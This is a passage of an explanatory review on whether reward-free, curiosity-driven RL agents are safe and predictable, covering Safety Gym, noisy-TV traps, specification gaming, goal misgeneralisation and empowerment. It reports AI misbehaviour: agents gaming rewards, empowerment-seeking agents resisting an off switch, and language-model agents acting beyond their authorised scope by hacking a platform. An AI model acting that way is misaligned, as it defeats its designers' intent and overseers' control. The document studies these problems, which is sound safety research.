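Safe reinforcement learning had a benchmark with a cost signal, Safety Gym, before URLB existed. Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced it in 2019 in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A simulated robot has to do a job, such as reaching a goal, among hazards and fragile objects. At each step, the environment returns a reward for progress on the job and a separate cost if the robot has entered a hazard or hit something it should avoid. An agent that reaches every goal by driving through the vases therefore gets both a high return and a high cost. Safety-Gymnasium, a later suite, uses the same design and includes tasks in which the robot incurs a cost for exceeding a speed limit. Such tasks would be a useful test for objectives like METRA's, which favour fast movement.

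Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium normally supply a task reward, so their results show how an agent balances a known task against known hazards. They provide little evidence of how an agent rewarded for novelty behaves near a vase. Laskin and colleagues list Safety Gym among the benchmarks suited to agents that train on a task, but they did not adopt its cost signal in URLB. As published, none of the four benchmarks combines the reward-free phase of URLB and ExORL with the record of harm in Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium.

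### What a combined test would record

Combining the two should not take much engineering. A researcher could turn off the task reward in Safety Gym, pretrain an agent on an intrinsic reward while logging the cost, and then turn the task reward back on for fine-tuning. In the basic version, the agent should not see the cost, because the test would then measure how well a safeguard works rather than how much harm an unrestrained exploration objective causes.

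Safety Gym's costs mostly concern things in the robot's way. For bodies like Walker and Jaco, the log would also need:

- falls, and the time spent on the ground
- the force of each contact, including contacts between parts of the robot's own body
- joints pushed to their limits, and the load on the motors
- movements outside the permitted workspace or above a speed limit
- objects moved or broken, and whether the robot could have restored them

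Researchers should log falls and collisions throughout pretraining, because an agent that does all its damage in the first 100,000 steps may look harmless by the end. They should keep separate totals for fine-tuning and for the finished policy, and report the worst runs alongside the average, since one hard collision can matter more than a hundred light ones. They would also need two control agents with the same body, one acting at random and one training on a task reward. Without the second, they couldn't tell whether a high number of falls came from unsupervised exploration or is normal for any agent learning to walk.

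Such a comparison might turn out in favour of pretraining. URLB's protocol needs 2.4 million steps to prepare one body for four tasks, two million of them for pretraining and 100,000 for each task. Training four agents to the reference level takes eight million. Let h_u be the average harm per step with unsupervised pretraining and fine-tuning, and h_t the average harm per step when training on the tasks alone. If both routes lead to equally good agents, pretraining causes less harm in total as long as

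2.4 h_u < 8 h_t

so its agents could do up to about 3.3 times as much damage per step before they came out worse. If the body had to learn only one task, the figures would be 2.1 million steps against two million, and pretraining would have almost no margin. A URLB score contains no information about either h_u or h_t.

A rough first estimate would not require new training, because Yarats and colleagues have released their ExORL datasets, which store the state before and after every action. The step that adds task rewards to these records could instead score them for safety. Walker's state includes the height of its torso, so a short program could count the falls under each of the eight exploration algorithms and under random actions. Measuring the force of the impacts would require replaying the movements in the simulator.

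## Why might these agents be harder to predict?

Researchers could log an exploring robot's falls and collisions, but people who share an office with it also want to know what it will do next. That may be harder to predict when nobody has given the robot a task.

"Predicting the robot" can mean at least three things. A supervisor may want to know its next action, such as whether it will turn left at the door. She may want to know the eventual outcome, such as where it will be at six o'clock and what it will have changed by then. Or she may only want to know whether it will ever enter a harmful state, such as being at the top of the stairs.

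An agent's behavior can be predictable in some respects but not others. A weak player can't guess a strong chess program's next move but can safely predict that the program will win. A robot that sends random commands to its wheels is unpredictable from moment to moment, but after an hour it will probably still be close to where it started. For safety, the most important prediction is whether the agent will reach harmful states. If the supervisor could be certain that the robot would stay away from the stairs, she could tolerate a lot of uncertainty about what else it would do.

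### No named outcome

One argument is that an exploration objective does not specify an outcome. A supervisor can predict that a well-trained robot rewarded for reaching spills will end up at a spill, but she has no such end point to go by if the robot is rewarded for visiting rarely visited places. This difference mostly affects predictions of the eventual outcome. Even a reward for reaching spills does not specify the route, so it is a poor guide to the robot's next action or to what it may knock over on the way.

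Even without an end point, a mathematician with complete knowledge of the environment could work out which policy earns the most intrinsic reward. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) do this in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* for an imaginary machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup, the agent permanently chooses one of two modes. In inspection mode, the display shows whether the alarm will ever ring and then goes blank. In play mode, the display never shows this, but it keeps responding to the agent's button presses with digits and random colours. The agent can observe the alarm in both modes.

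Viteri and colleagues prove that several standard exploration rewards favour play, although most people would expect a "curious" agent to inspect. An agent that inspects learns one extra fact, and it could still simulate everything it would have seen in play mode, because the display follows a known random rule. One of these rewards is higher for observations the agent has seen less often. A blank display produces the same observation repeatedly, so if the agent's score covers 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises this reward skips the inspection. A reward for surprising observations also favours play, because the random colours work like the noisy television. By contrast, some rewards based on what the agent learns about the world always favour better exploration, at least when there are finitely many possible worlds.

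These proofs concern the best possible policies, and a trained agent may fall short of them. Still, the example suggests that the formula is a better guide to an agent's behavior than the word "curiosity". In a real office, however, nobody knows the environment well enough to do the calculation.

### A reward that changes with experience

Another argument is that the reward itself changes as new things become familiar. A common exploration bonus for a place visited N times is 1/√N. Suppose that a robot can go to a hallway, a workshop or a ledge, and always picks the place with the highest bonus:

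| Place | Visits so far | Bonus | Visits after 96 more to the ledge | Bonus then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | 100 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.1 |
| Workshop | 25 | 0.2 | 25 | 0.2 |
| Ledge | 4 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.1 |

The robot first picks the ledge and switches to the workshop after 96 more visits there. The two options are level after only 21 more visits, so a robot that recalculated each time would switch much sooner. A neural network changes its policy gradually, so it may keep returning to the ledge after that point.

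The same formula gives a different choice if the robot's history is different. If the robot had visited the hallway 4 times, the ledge 25 times and the workshop 100 times, it would pick the hallway. A fixed task reward of 1 for the workshop and 0 elsewhere ranks the places the same way no matter how often the robot has visited them.

To predict the agent's next action, an observer needs the log of its past visits as well as the reward formula. With both, the prediction is simple arithmetic. In *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, Creus Castanyer and Romoff (2023) add a summary of past visits to the state, which turns the changing reward into a fixed function of what the agent observes. This improved the performance of several exploration methods. A human observer could use the same summary when the agent counts visits to places, but this is much harder when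 the log consists of the weights of a network that predicts camera images.

The changing reward also makes the eventual outcome harder to foresee, because a test covers only the policy the agent has at the time, and further learning can change it. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) describes a similar problem in open-ended AI, meaning systems that continually generate new behaviours: constraints that suited an earlier stage can stop working, so people have to keep revising them. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, had already asked whether anyone could predictably control the creativity of such systems. Their concern applies only partly to unsupervised pretraining, where the reward formula stays fixed and designers can stop the learning at any time. Once they freeze a policy that has no access to its visit history,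 it will keep responding to the same state in the same way, so the changing reward no longer makes it harder to predict.

Harm is still possible because the ledge stops attracting the robot only after about a hundred visits, or at least 25 if the robot recalculates after each one.

### Spread without randomness

Entropy objectives reward an agent for spreading its visits across states, but an agent can do this and still be predictable. Suppose two robots move around a four-room office. One visits the rooms in a fixed order, and the other picks one of the four at random for each visit. Both spend a quarter of their visits in each room, so both have the maximum state entropy of 1.39 nats. After watching for a few minutes, a supervisor can predict every move of the first robot but can only guess where the second will go.

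The *entropy rate* captures this difference. It is the average uncertainty that remains about the next state after seeing the path so far:

h = lim (1/T) H(X₀, X₁, …, X_T) as T → ∞

Here X_t is the state at step t, and H is the entropy of the whole path. The robot on rounds has an entropy rate of 0, and the one that picks at random has a rate of 1.39 per visit. *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization* (Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues, 2023) uses the entropy rate to measure how predictable an agent's path is, and notes that an agent can have a rate near zero while spreading its time across many states.

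In principle, an agent can spread its visits across states without acting randomly. Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022) prove in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* that a deterministic policy can cover states as evenly as possible within a single run if it can take its history into account. A policy that sees only the current state generally does worse. For example, at a junction it has to pass twice, it can't tell which branch it has already taken, so it may have to choose at random. But finding the best policy with memory is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows. Randomness in today's agents therefore comes more from the methods used than from the goal of spreading out.

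Aiming for broad coverage lets a supervisor predict the outcome quite precisely. If training with an objective like ROVER succeeds, she can expect the robot to divide its time as evenly as the building allows. She could not predict a cleaning robot's timetable as precisely, because it depends on where people spill things.

An agent that divides its time evenly among places also spends time in the hazardous ones. If the ledge is one of 100 equally accessible places, an agent with perfectly even coverage spends 1% of its time there, or 20,000 of two million steps. The supervisor knows roughly how often the robot will be on the ledge, but that is far too often.

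### Why danger stays new

Dangerous states can remain novel because the agent rarely reaches them or doesn't stay long. A robot can roll around the workshop for minutes, but its time on the ledge may end with a fall after one step. Suppose each trip to the workshop adds 25 visits to the count and each trip to the ledge adds one. After 25 trips to each, the workshop has 625 visits and a bonus of 0.04, while the ledge has 25 visits and a bonus of 0.2. The robot has gone to both places equally often, but the ledge's bonus is five times as large because falls cut its trips there short.

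*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) tentatively suggests that an agent kept returning to hazards in video games because they were rare, although that agent also had a task reward. The argument also has exceptions. If a fall ends the episode, as in Gym, the robot has a reason to keep off the ledge. A familiar danger, such as a hot stove in a busy kitchen, would soon lose its bonus.

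Where the argument holds, it makes one kind of prediction easier, because someone who knows which states are dangerous and rarely visited should expect the agent to try them. It doesn't help anyone predict dangers that nobody has thought of, or when the agent will visit the known ones.

### Curiosity and the cat

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a much stronger result about harm, for agents of a different kind. Their agents maximise an ordinary reward between 0 and 1, in a world that never restarts. Such an agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, with probability 1,

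V*(h_t) − V^π(h_t) → 0

in every environment that a computer could simulate. Here h_t is the agent's history up to time t, V^π is the value it can expect from its own policy, and V* is the best value available from that point on. Values are normalised so that 1 means maximal reward forever. The requirement is more modest than it looks. An agent stuck in a pit satisfies it by doing as well as anyone could in the pit.

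The theorem also assumes "No Heaven", which means that no course of action in the true environment leads to nearly maximal reward forever. If this holds, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event is inaccessible when there is no longer any recognisable, recurring situation in which a fixed course of action would have at least some minimum chance of causing it. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent with ordinary abilities in the real world can normally destroy itself.

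The proof considers what the agent could miss by giving up. Suppose a robot has driven along the ledge a thousand times, gained nothing and decided never to do it again. There is a computable world that matches everything it has seen so far, but in which the next drive brings maximal reward forever. In that world, a robot that has given up will always fall short of the optimum. Since the guarantee covers every computable world, the robot must try the ledge, and every other computable course of action, infinitely often if the opportunity keeps recurring. If each attempt has a probability of at least ε of destroying the robot, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.01, this bound is 37% after 100 attempts and less than 1% after 500.

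A weaker version covers agents that approach the optimum only on average over time. For them, the event either happens or stops being regularly accessible.

The theorem has no time limit, so destruction might come long after any real robot would have worn out. It also depends on the guarantee covering all computable environments. AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable world, weighted by its probability, is not asymptotically optimal and may at some point decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk. Cohen and colleagues think this is reasonable. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but never tried it.

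Pretrained agents like those in URLB have no such guarantee, and their training normally restarts after each episode. The agents in the theorem have a task reward, so it also cannot show that removing the reward makes matters worse. But the argument that endless retrying leads to disaster still applies. A robot that always picks the highest 1/√N bonus keeps returning to every place, because the bonuses elsewhere fall until the neglected place has the highest bonus again. If each visit to the ledge carries a 1% risk of a fall, the 96 visits in the table carry a 62% risk of at least one fall.

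### Empowerment and power

Some intrinsic rewards favour control instead of novelty. *Empowerment* measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) describes it as the capacity of a channel from actions to observations:

E(s) = max I(A; O)

A is a sequence of actions starting in state s, O is the later observation, I is the mutual information between them, and the maximum is taken over all ways of choosing the actions. When chance plays no part, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can bring about. A robot in a hallway that can reach any of eight rooms has an empowerment of log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If it is locked in a cupboard where its actions change nothing, its empowerment is 0.

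*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains that empowerment was meant to unify drives as different as accumulating money, leading a gang and keeping one's blood sugar steady. All of these increase what an organism can do.

The supervisor can predict more about a robot that maximises empowerment than about one that seeks novelty. She can expect it to keep its battery charged, stay out of dead ends, and avoid the ledge if a fall would leave it unable to move. She can also expect trouble with the off switch, since a robot that is switched off has an empowerment of 0. But the robot may seek control over something trivial. In the alarm example, an agent that maximises empowerment chooses play mode, because its button presses can then change a digit on the display.

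This bears on a wider debate about whether AI agents will seek power. The usual argument is that power is useful for a great many goals, so agents with very different goals will seek it. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proved conditions under which reward functions tend to favour power-seeking, but acknowledged that nobody yet understood formally when this would disempower others. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that even if power would help agents achieve their goals, it does not follow that actual agents will seek it.

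That gap is narrower when the reward is empowerment itself, because training then reinforces control directly. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) argues that power-seeking can come from a drive to reduce uncertainty and keep options open, as well as from an external goal. Its argument concerns an idealised agent, however, and exact empowerment is hard to compute. The reward's time horizon probably matters a great deal too. A robot rewarded for control over the next second has more to gain from keeping its balance than from getting access to more of the building.

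Designers can also reward an agent for the power of the humans around it. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) develops an objective of this kind, which aggregates human power fairly across people and over time. Such an agent would have a reason to leave keys where people can find them, for example, but its designers have to model what people want and can do, which requires much more than an ordinary exploration objective does.

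### Rewards for regularity

Intrinsic rewards don't have to favour the unfamiliar at all. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, short for "surprise minimizing reinforcement learning", reward an agent for reaching states that resemble those it has already seen in the current episode:

r = ln p(s)

where p(s) is the probability that a model fitted to those earlier states gives to the new one. With no other reward, SMiRL learned to play Tetris almost perfectly, because a board that fills up keeps producing new patterns while a nearly empty one stays much the same. It learned to dodge fireballs in the shooting game Doom. A simulated humanoid sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself against the ground and stop at the edge, where agents trained to seek novelty jumped off.

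SMiRL works best in unstable environments, where keeping order takes effort. In a quiet environment, the agent can get a high reward by doing almost nothing. What counts as surprising also depends on what the agent can observe and what it is used to. When Berseth and colleagues started the Tetris agent's memory with a checkerboard pattern, it began building checkerboards. An office robot trained this way might behave very regularly and still cause problems, because it could raise its reward by shutting the door on people, who are the least predictable thing in the building.

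Jarne Ornia and colleagues train an agent to maximise its task return minus k times the entropy rate, where k sets how much predictability counts. They point out that reinforcement learning normally gives agents no incentive to be predictable, even when they have a task, and that many algorithms encourage random actions to help exploration. Agents trained on a task can therefore be hard to predict too, not just agents trained to explore.

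In a simulated highway test, their agents slowed down and stopped overtaking, and their episodes lasted about 30 steps, compared with 24 for the same kind of agent without the extra term. At a roundabout, they drove through at a constant high speed because most of the uncertainty lay there. A human driver could have predicted this behaviour but might not have felt safe sharing the roundabout with them. The most predictable agents there averaged a reward of about 18 and episodes of 23 steps, compared with 29 and 33 for the best of the others, though results varied widely between runs.

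### Would a curious AI keep people around?

When Elon Musk presented his new company, xAI, in 2023, he argued that a "maximally curious" AI that tries to understand the universe would be on humanity's side, since "humanity is just much more interesting than not". He preferred this to programming morality into an AI, which raises the question of whose morality to use.

An agent that seeks novelty and looks far enough ahead has a reason to preserve its richest sources of novelty. A smashed vase is new only once, while a person does something new every day. But this predicts the outcome only loosely, because the agent might get even more novelty by provoking people than by leaving them in peace.

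Scott Alexander replied in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies seldom benefits the flies. A curious AI might find human suffering as interesting as human flourishing, or learn what it wanted from simulations of people and have no further use for real people. It might also lose interest in humans, as the agent loses interest in the hallway in the 1/√N example.

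Alexander also objected that nobody knows how to give an AI this goal. Training rewards behaviour that looks curious, which many different goals could produce. By some formal measures of complexity, random noise is more interesting than people. In the alarm example, a small proven case of this, a reward for surprise makes the agent prefer random colours to a fact about its world. The LessWrong forum post *maximal curiousity is not useful* likewise argues that maximal curiosity would be about as hard to instil as human values.

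Alexander also compared what people could do if they turned out to be wrong. If an AI follows orders, its owners can tell it to be curious and tell it to stop when it starts doing harm, but they can't stop it with an order if curiosity is its main goal. Designers who pretrain a robot on novelty are in a somewhat better position than the owners of such an AI, because they can still fine-tune the robot or switch it off if they notice the problem in time.

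## How have they behaved, compared with agents given a task?

Most of the evidence on how curious agents behave comes from video games. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games, with prediction error as the only reward. The methods are old now, but the study is still useful for its descriptions of what the agents did without an assigned task.

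The agents never received the game score. Burda and colleagues also removed the signal that marks the end of an episode, because it can reveal the task, as can the falls that end an episode in Gym. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, an agent that earns 1 for every step it stays alive will get a high score. The researchers used the scores only afterwards, as a rough measure of what the agents had learned.

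### Playing without a score

Agents that used the inverse-dynamics encoding from ICM scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games, although the paper's appendix gives about 71% for most of training. Random play is a weak baseline, but in some games the curious agents came close to agents trained on the score. In Breakout, each run of hits leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks, which is harder to predict, so the agent earned points as a by-product of looking for new patterns. In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained on 2,048 simultaneous copies of the game reached 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

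Burda and colleagues think curiosity-driven agents score well in games partly because designers arrange games so that playing well leads to new things to see. A reward for novelty therefore tends to agree with the score. Offices aren't designed this way, and a robot that opens every cabinet in the building sees plenty of new things without doing anything useful. The high scores are therefore weak evidence that curiosity would lead to the behaviour people want outside games.

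Even in games, curiosity didn't always lead to good scores. In Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents did worse than random play. In Pong, the agent's episodes kept getting longer while its score levelled off, because it had learned to keep the ball bouncing instead of winning points. When Burda and colleagues had curious agents control both paddles, the rallies eventually lasted so long that they broke the Atari emulator, which began cycling through background colours and stopped responding to the agents. Someone might have predicted long rallies from the reward formula, but probably not from knowing only that the agents were playing Pong.

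### Staying alive out of boredom

The agents also learned to avoid dying, although they lost no points for it. Dying sent them back to the beginning of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well, so they earned little reward there. Burda and colleagues write that "death is just another transition to the agent", which avoids it only if what follows is boring.

This caution was an accident of how the games restart. A robot that falls down a staircase into a basement it has never seen would earn a high reward at the bottom, if its sensors survived. The incentive also reversed in *Deep Curiosity Search* (2018), which rewarded agents for entering new squares of a grid laid over the game. Losing a life reset the grid, so the old squares counted as new again. Videos of the agents suggested that when the grid reset too often, they fell into a loop of "suicidal leaps", each of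 which earned some intrinsic reward, ended a life and reset the grid.

A designer who wants a curious agent to avoid failure therefore has to consider what the agent experiences after failing and whether the program keeps its record of what is familiar. In these studies, both were details of the training set-up, unrelated to how harmful the failure was.

### The noisy television

Schmidhuber worried that randomness would trap a curious agent, and Burda and colleagues tested this in a virtual maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and received a task reward of 1 for reaching it. Agents with only the task reward never found the goal, while agents that also had a curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Agents learned far more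 slowly with the television, though some reached the goal consistently after enough training. Because these agents also had a task reward, the experiment shows curiosity interfering with a task. An agent with only a curiosity reward would have had even less reason to leave the screen.

Suppose the screen shows either 0 or 1, with equal probability. The best prediction is 0.5, and its squared error is always 0.25. A new corridor might start with an error of 1, but that error falls towards 0 as the model learns. Because the agent's reward is its prediction error, the screen eventually becomes the best source of reward in the building, however long the agent watches it.

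Burda and colleagues had not seen this happen in their ordinary games, but *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* soon reported a case. An agent with a prediction-error bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms in Montezuma's Revenge. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so when the agent stood near the boundary between the rooms, it couldn't predict which room it would be in next.

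Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, describe a curious agent playing Bank Heist, a game in which the player drives a getaway car through mazes and robs banks. The banks move to random places each time the car moves from one maze to another. The agent kept driving in and out of mazes and dropping dynamite, because it could predict neither the banks nor the explosions. Occasionally a bank appeared on top of the car, which added to the score. The score therefore rose sharply just as the agent stopped exploring the maze, and an evaluator who looked only at the score would have mistaken the trap for good play.

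### Remedies for the television

An early remedy, the inverse-dynamics encoding, fails when the agent holds the remote control, because the agent can then affect the screen. RND avoids predicting random outcomes, but every new picture on the screen is still an unfamiliar input. Mavor-Parker and colleagues gave agents an action that replaced the game screen with a random photograph, and agents using either method got stuck on the photographs. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reports the same failure for RND when the agent sees fresh random pixels at each visit.

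Mavor-Parker and colleagues proposed that the agent should also learn to predict how noisy each outcome is, and subtract this from its reward:

r = (s′ − ŝ′)² − ησ̂²

where ŝ′ is the predicted next state, σ̂² is the predicted noise and η sets how much the noise counts. Their agents ignored the television in small grid mazes and did much better than the others in noisy versions of Mario and Space Invaders. The noise estimate may be wrong in unfamiliar places, however, which is where an exploring agent spends much of its time.

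A more recent remedy goes back to Schmidhuber's idea of rewarding improvement. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, call their version learning-progress monitoring. It compares the model's error with the error it would have made before its latest update:

r = g(o, a) − ln(current error)

Here o is the observation, a is the action, and g is a second network that estimates the logarithm of the earlier error. If the model has learned nothing, the two terms cancel.

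The second network is there because a single observation can make the model seem to have improved when it hasn't. Suppose that the model predicts 0.5 for the random screen, sees a 1 and shifts its prediction to 0.55. Its error on that observation falls from 0.25 to about 0.20, but it is no better at predicting the next one. *Curiosity-Critic* found that when the reward is the improvement after a single update, the agent can be rewarded for noise in this way and may then explore less well than one acting at random. Hou and colleagues avoid this by estimating the average earlier error.

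The table compares the rules in three situations, with η set to 1. The vase is breakable but obeys physics, so its predicted noise is 0.

| Situation | Error before the update | Error now, which is the plain curiosity reward | Error minus predicted noise | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random screen | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Toppling a vase, partly learned | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
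| Familiar corridor | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |

Both remedies remove the reward for watching the screen, but the robot still earns a reward for toppling the vase, because they deal with noise and don't make exploration safer. They could even increase the damage, since a robot stuck in front of a television breaks nothing.

Learning progress works fairly well as a way to explore. Hou and colleagues tested seven methods in a simulation of a car on a hill, first normally and then with a control that replaced the car's readings with random numbers. Learning-progress agents covered 76.5% of the possible situations in the normal version, behind four other methods, and 67.0% in the noisy version, more than any other method. Agents with the inverse-dynamics encoding dropped from 90.9% to 12.8%. Disagreement agents covered 61.0% with noise, but results varied so much across the five runs that their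 gap from the learning-progress agents may not be meaningful. Although Hou and colleagues have an interest in the success of their own method, they describe robust exploration around noise as an open problem.

### Dancing with skulls

Montezuma's Revenge is a game with locked doors, moving skulls and laser gates, and reinforcement learning had made little progress on it because points are rare. In October 2018, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* reported that agents trained on the novelty bonus alone consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level, and one run found 21. In the setting that explored most, four of the five runs had a best score of 6,700, compared with an average human score of 4,753. The agents collected keys because keys led to new rooms. Their scores did not stay that high, because they had no reason to keep doing something once it became repetitive.

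The paper's best-known observation is about other agents, which received both the novelty bonus and the game score. Once such an agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often settled into a pattern the paper calls "dancing with skulls". It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers saw similar behaviour in Pitfall!, a jungle game.

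They did not test their explanation that such dangers stay rare in the agent's experience. One recorded episode fits it, since the bonus jumped when the agent lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy, but the bonus also jumped when the agent picked up an object. The bonus should also shrink as an agent repeats the same pattern, so rarity alone might not keep the agent dancing for long. The paper doesn't report how often the agents danced or compare them with agents that had only one of the two rewards.

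Still, the dance began when the agent had no more reward to gain from the task, which suggests that the task reward had kept it busy rather than made it careful. A cleaning robot with a small novelty bonus might behave well while there is cleaning to do and cause problems once the floor is clean. Testing it only while the floor is dirty would miss this.

### Agents that were given a task

Agents given a task reward sometimes engage in *specification gaming*, earning a high reward by doing something their designers did not want. In 2016, an OpenAI agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to circle repeatedly through three targets, which earned more points than finishing the race. Several researchers have seen agents in Road Runner get killed near the end of the first level so that they could replay it for more points. Burda and colleagues saw the opposite in their curious agents,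 which were not trained on the score and stayed alive because restarting offered them little that was new.

The mistake can be as small as a missing penalty. In 1998, researchers at the Niels Bohr Institute rewarded an agent on a simulated bicycle for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles. If it earned 1 for every metre towards a distant goal, a circle 40 metres across would take it 40 metres closer and then 40 metres back, so every lap would earn 40 and the agent would never have to arrive. Subtracting 1 for each metre in the wrong direction would reduce the reward for a lap to 0.

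In these cases the designers could have found the problem by studying the reward formula, at least with hindsight. *Goal misgeneralisation* is harder to see in advance, because the reward is correct and the agent does well in training. In a new situation, the agent competently pursues some other goal. It then scores poorly on the reward it was given, unlike an agent that games its reward, which scores highly.

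*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers later moved it elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. Going right had earned the same reward as getting the coin throughout training, and was apparently easier to learn.

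The part of the program that chose actions and the part that estimated future reward had learned different goals. The estimate was highest just before the wall at the end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues made this wall permeable, the agents ran through it and kept going all 114 times they reached it. A supervisor relying on the reward estimates would therefore have predicted the agents' behavior incorrectly.

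The size of the effect in CoinRun depends on what the trained agent is compared with. *CoinRun* (2023), which promotes an alternative training method, reports that a standard agent still got the coin in 59.13% of the levels. But an agent that just kept running and jumping to the right got it in 55.50%, since the coin was often in the way. The trained agent was hardly better at getting coins than one that ignored them, so its success rate is little evidence of partial understanding.

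More varied training can reduce misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level, and the agents then found coins anywhere in the level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) varied the training levels at random and still found misgeneralisation in grid worlds. Methods that select the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result prevented it more reliably, though not always.

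According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI agents built on language models also acted outside their authorised scope while pursuing a task in 2026, when they hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

### Does a task reward make behaviour more predictable?

A supervisor can use a task reward to predict the outcome, but in CoinRun that prediction was wrong once the coin moved. The agents still behaved consistently. Langosco and colleagues found that agents trained with different random seeds learned the same wrong goal, so anyone who had watched one agent in a test level could have predicted the next one fairly well.

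Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measured this kind of regularity on a larger scale. They trained 108 agents to find a particular object, such as a red cross, in small mazes. Some agents then had a second round of training with a different object. The researchers tested the agents in mazes that each held two objects, using all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which one the agent reached first. For each agent, they gave every object a score and used the scores to predict the agent's choices for pairs that had not been used to calculate them. In 89.73% of cases, they correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

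So these agents had fairly stable preferences in situations for which nobody had trained them, but those preferences were hard to predict. Brown and Young found that agents' preferences usually depended more on an object's shape than its colour. An earlier maze test by Langosco and colleagues found the opposite. Agents trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The two studies used different objects and mazes, but a supervisor who relied on either result to predict the other would have been wrong.

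Brown and Young could predict much of the behaviour by modelling the agent's whole training history. A goal from the first round of training often still influenced the agent after the second, even when the second task did not reward it. In unsupervised pretraining, the first round teaches exploration and the second is fine-tuning. If exploration habits also persist, a robot might keep some of its tendency to explore unfamiliar rooms after learning to clean. But this is a guess, because both rounds in the experiment used task rewards.

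Curious agents show some regularity too. *Developmental Curiosity and Social Interaction in Virtual Agents* (2023) compared several intrinsic rewards and found that each seemed to produce a distinct, recognisable pattern of behaviour that was consistent across seeds. Agents trained with one of the rewards, for example, spent much of their time hitting a ball. This counts against the idea that an agent without a task could do anything. But the study used only three seeds. If one training run in five produced a dangerous habit, the chance of not seeing it would be about half in three runs (0.8³ ≈ 0.51) and 11% in ten.

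Exploring agents may also be easier for people to understand than their lack of a task suggests. *Evaluating Agents without Rewards* (2020) studied 26 agents in three Atari games and Minecraft. Agents that saw more varied things, or learned more about their world, tended to play more like humans, and these measures correlated with human-like play more strongly than the task reward did. An observer might therefore predict such an agent reasonably well by asking what a curious person would do, as long as the environment is one that people explore for fun.

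A direct comparison would require training both kinds of agent under the same conditions. Two studies come close. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) put a goal-directed agent and an agent with an RND bonus in a maze with a noisy television. The RND agent spent roughly two to four times as long in the television room and visited 91% of the possible states, while the goal-directed agent visited 36%. The two agents used different learning algorithms, so the goal may not explain the difference.

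*Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026) controls for this better. It includes agents trained on various intrinsic rewards and one trained to find the source of a smell, all with the same network architecture and optimiser settings. But the study is about how well such agents capture the behaviour of real fruit flies, so it doesn't show how predictable the agents themselves are.

No published study seems to have compared the predictability of matched agents with and without a task reward across many seeds, though it would not be very hard to do. Researchers could train 20 agents of each kind in the same building, let observers study ten of each kind along with the reward formula, and ask them to predict where each of the other ten will be in an hour and whether it will have entered a forbidden room. They could then change the building and ask again. The CoinRun results suggest that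 the observers would predict the task-trained agents less accurately after the change, but nobody knows whether they would do even worse with the curious agents.

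## Can a limit on costs make the learned behaviour safe?

Designers may not need to predict everything a curious robot will do if they can limit the damage. They first decide which states are harmful. The environment can then return a cost signal alongside the reward, as Safety Gym does, and the robot has to keep its total cost low while it explores. Several research groups have tried this in unsupervised pretraining.

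### Reward with a limit on cost

A *constrained Markov decision process* is the standard formal version of this idea. It adds a cost function c(s, a) and a limit d to the usual states, actions and rewards. The agent looks for the policy that solves

maximise E[Σ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

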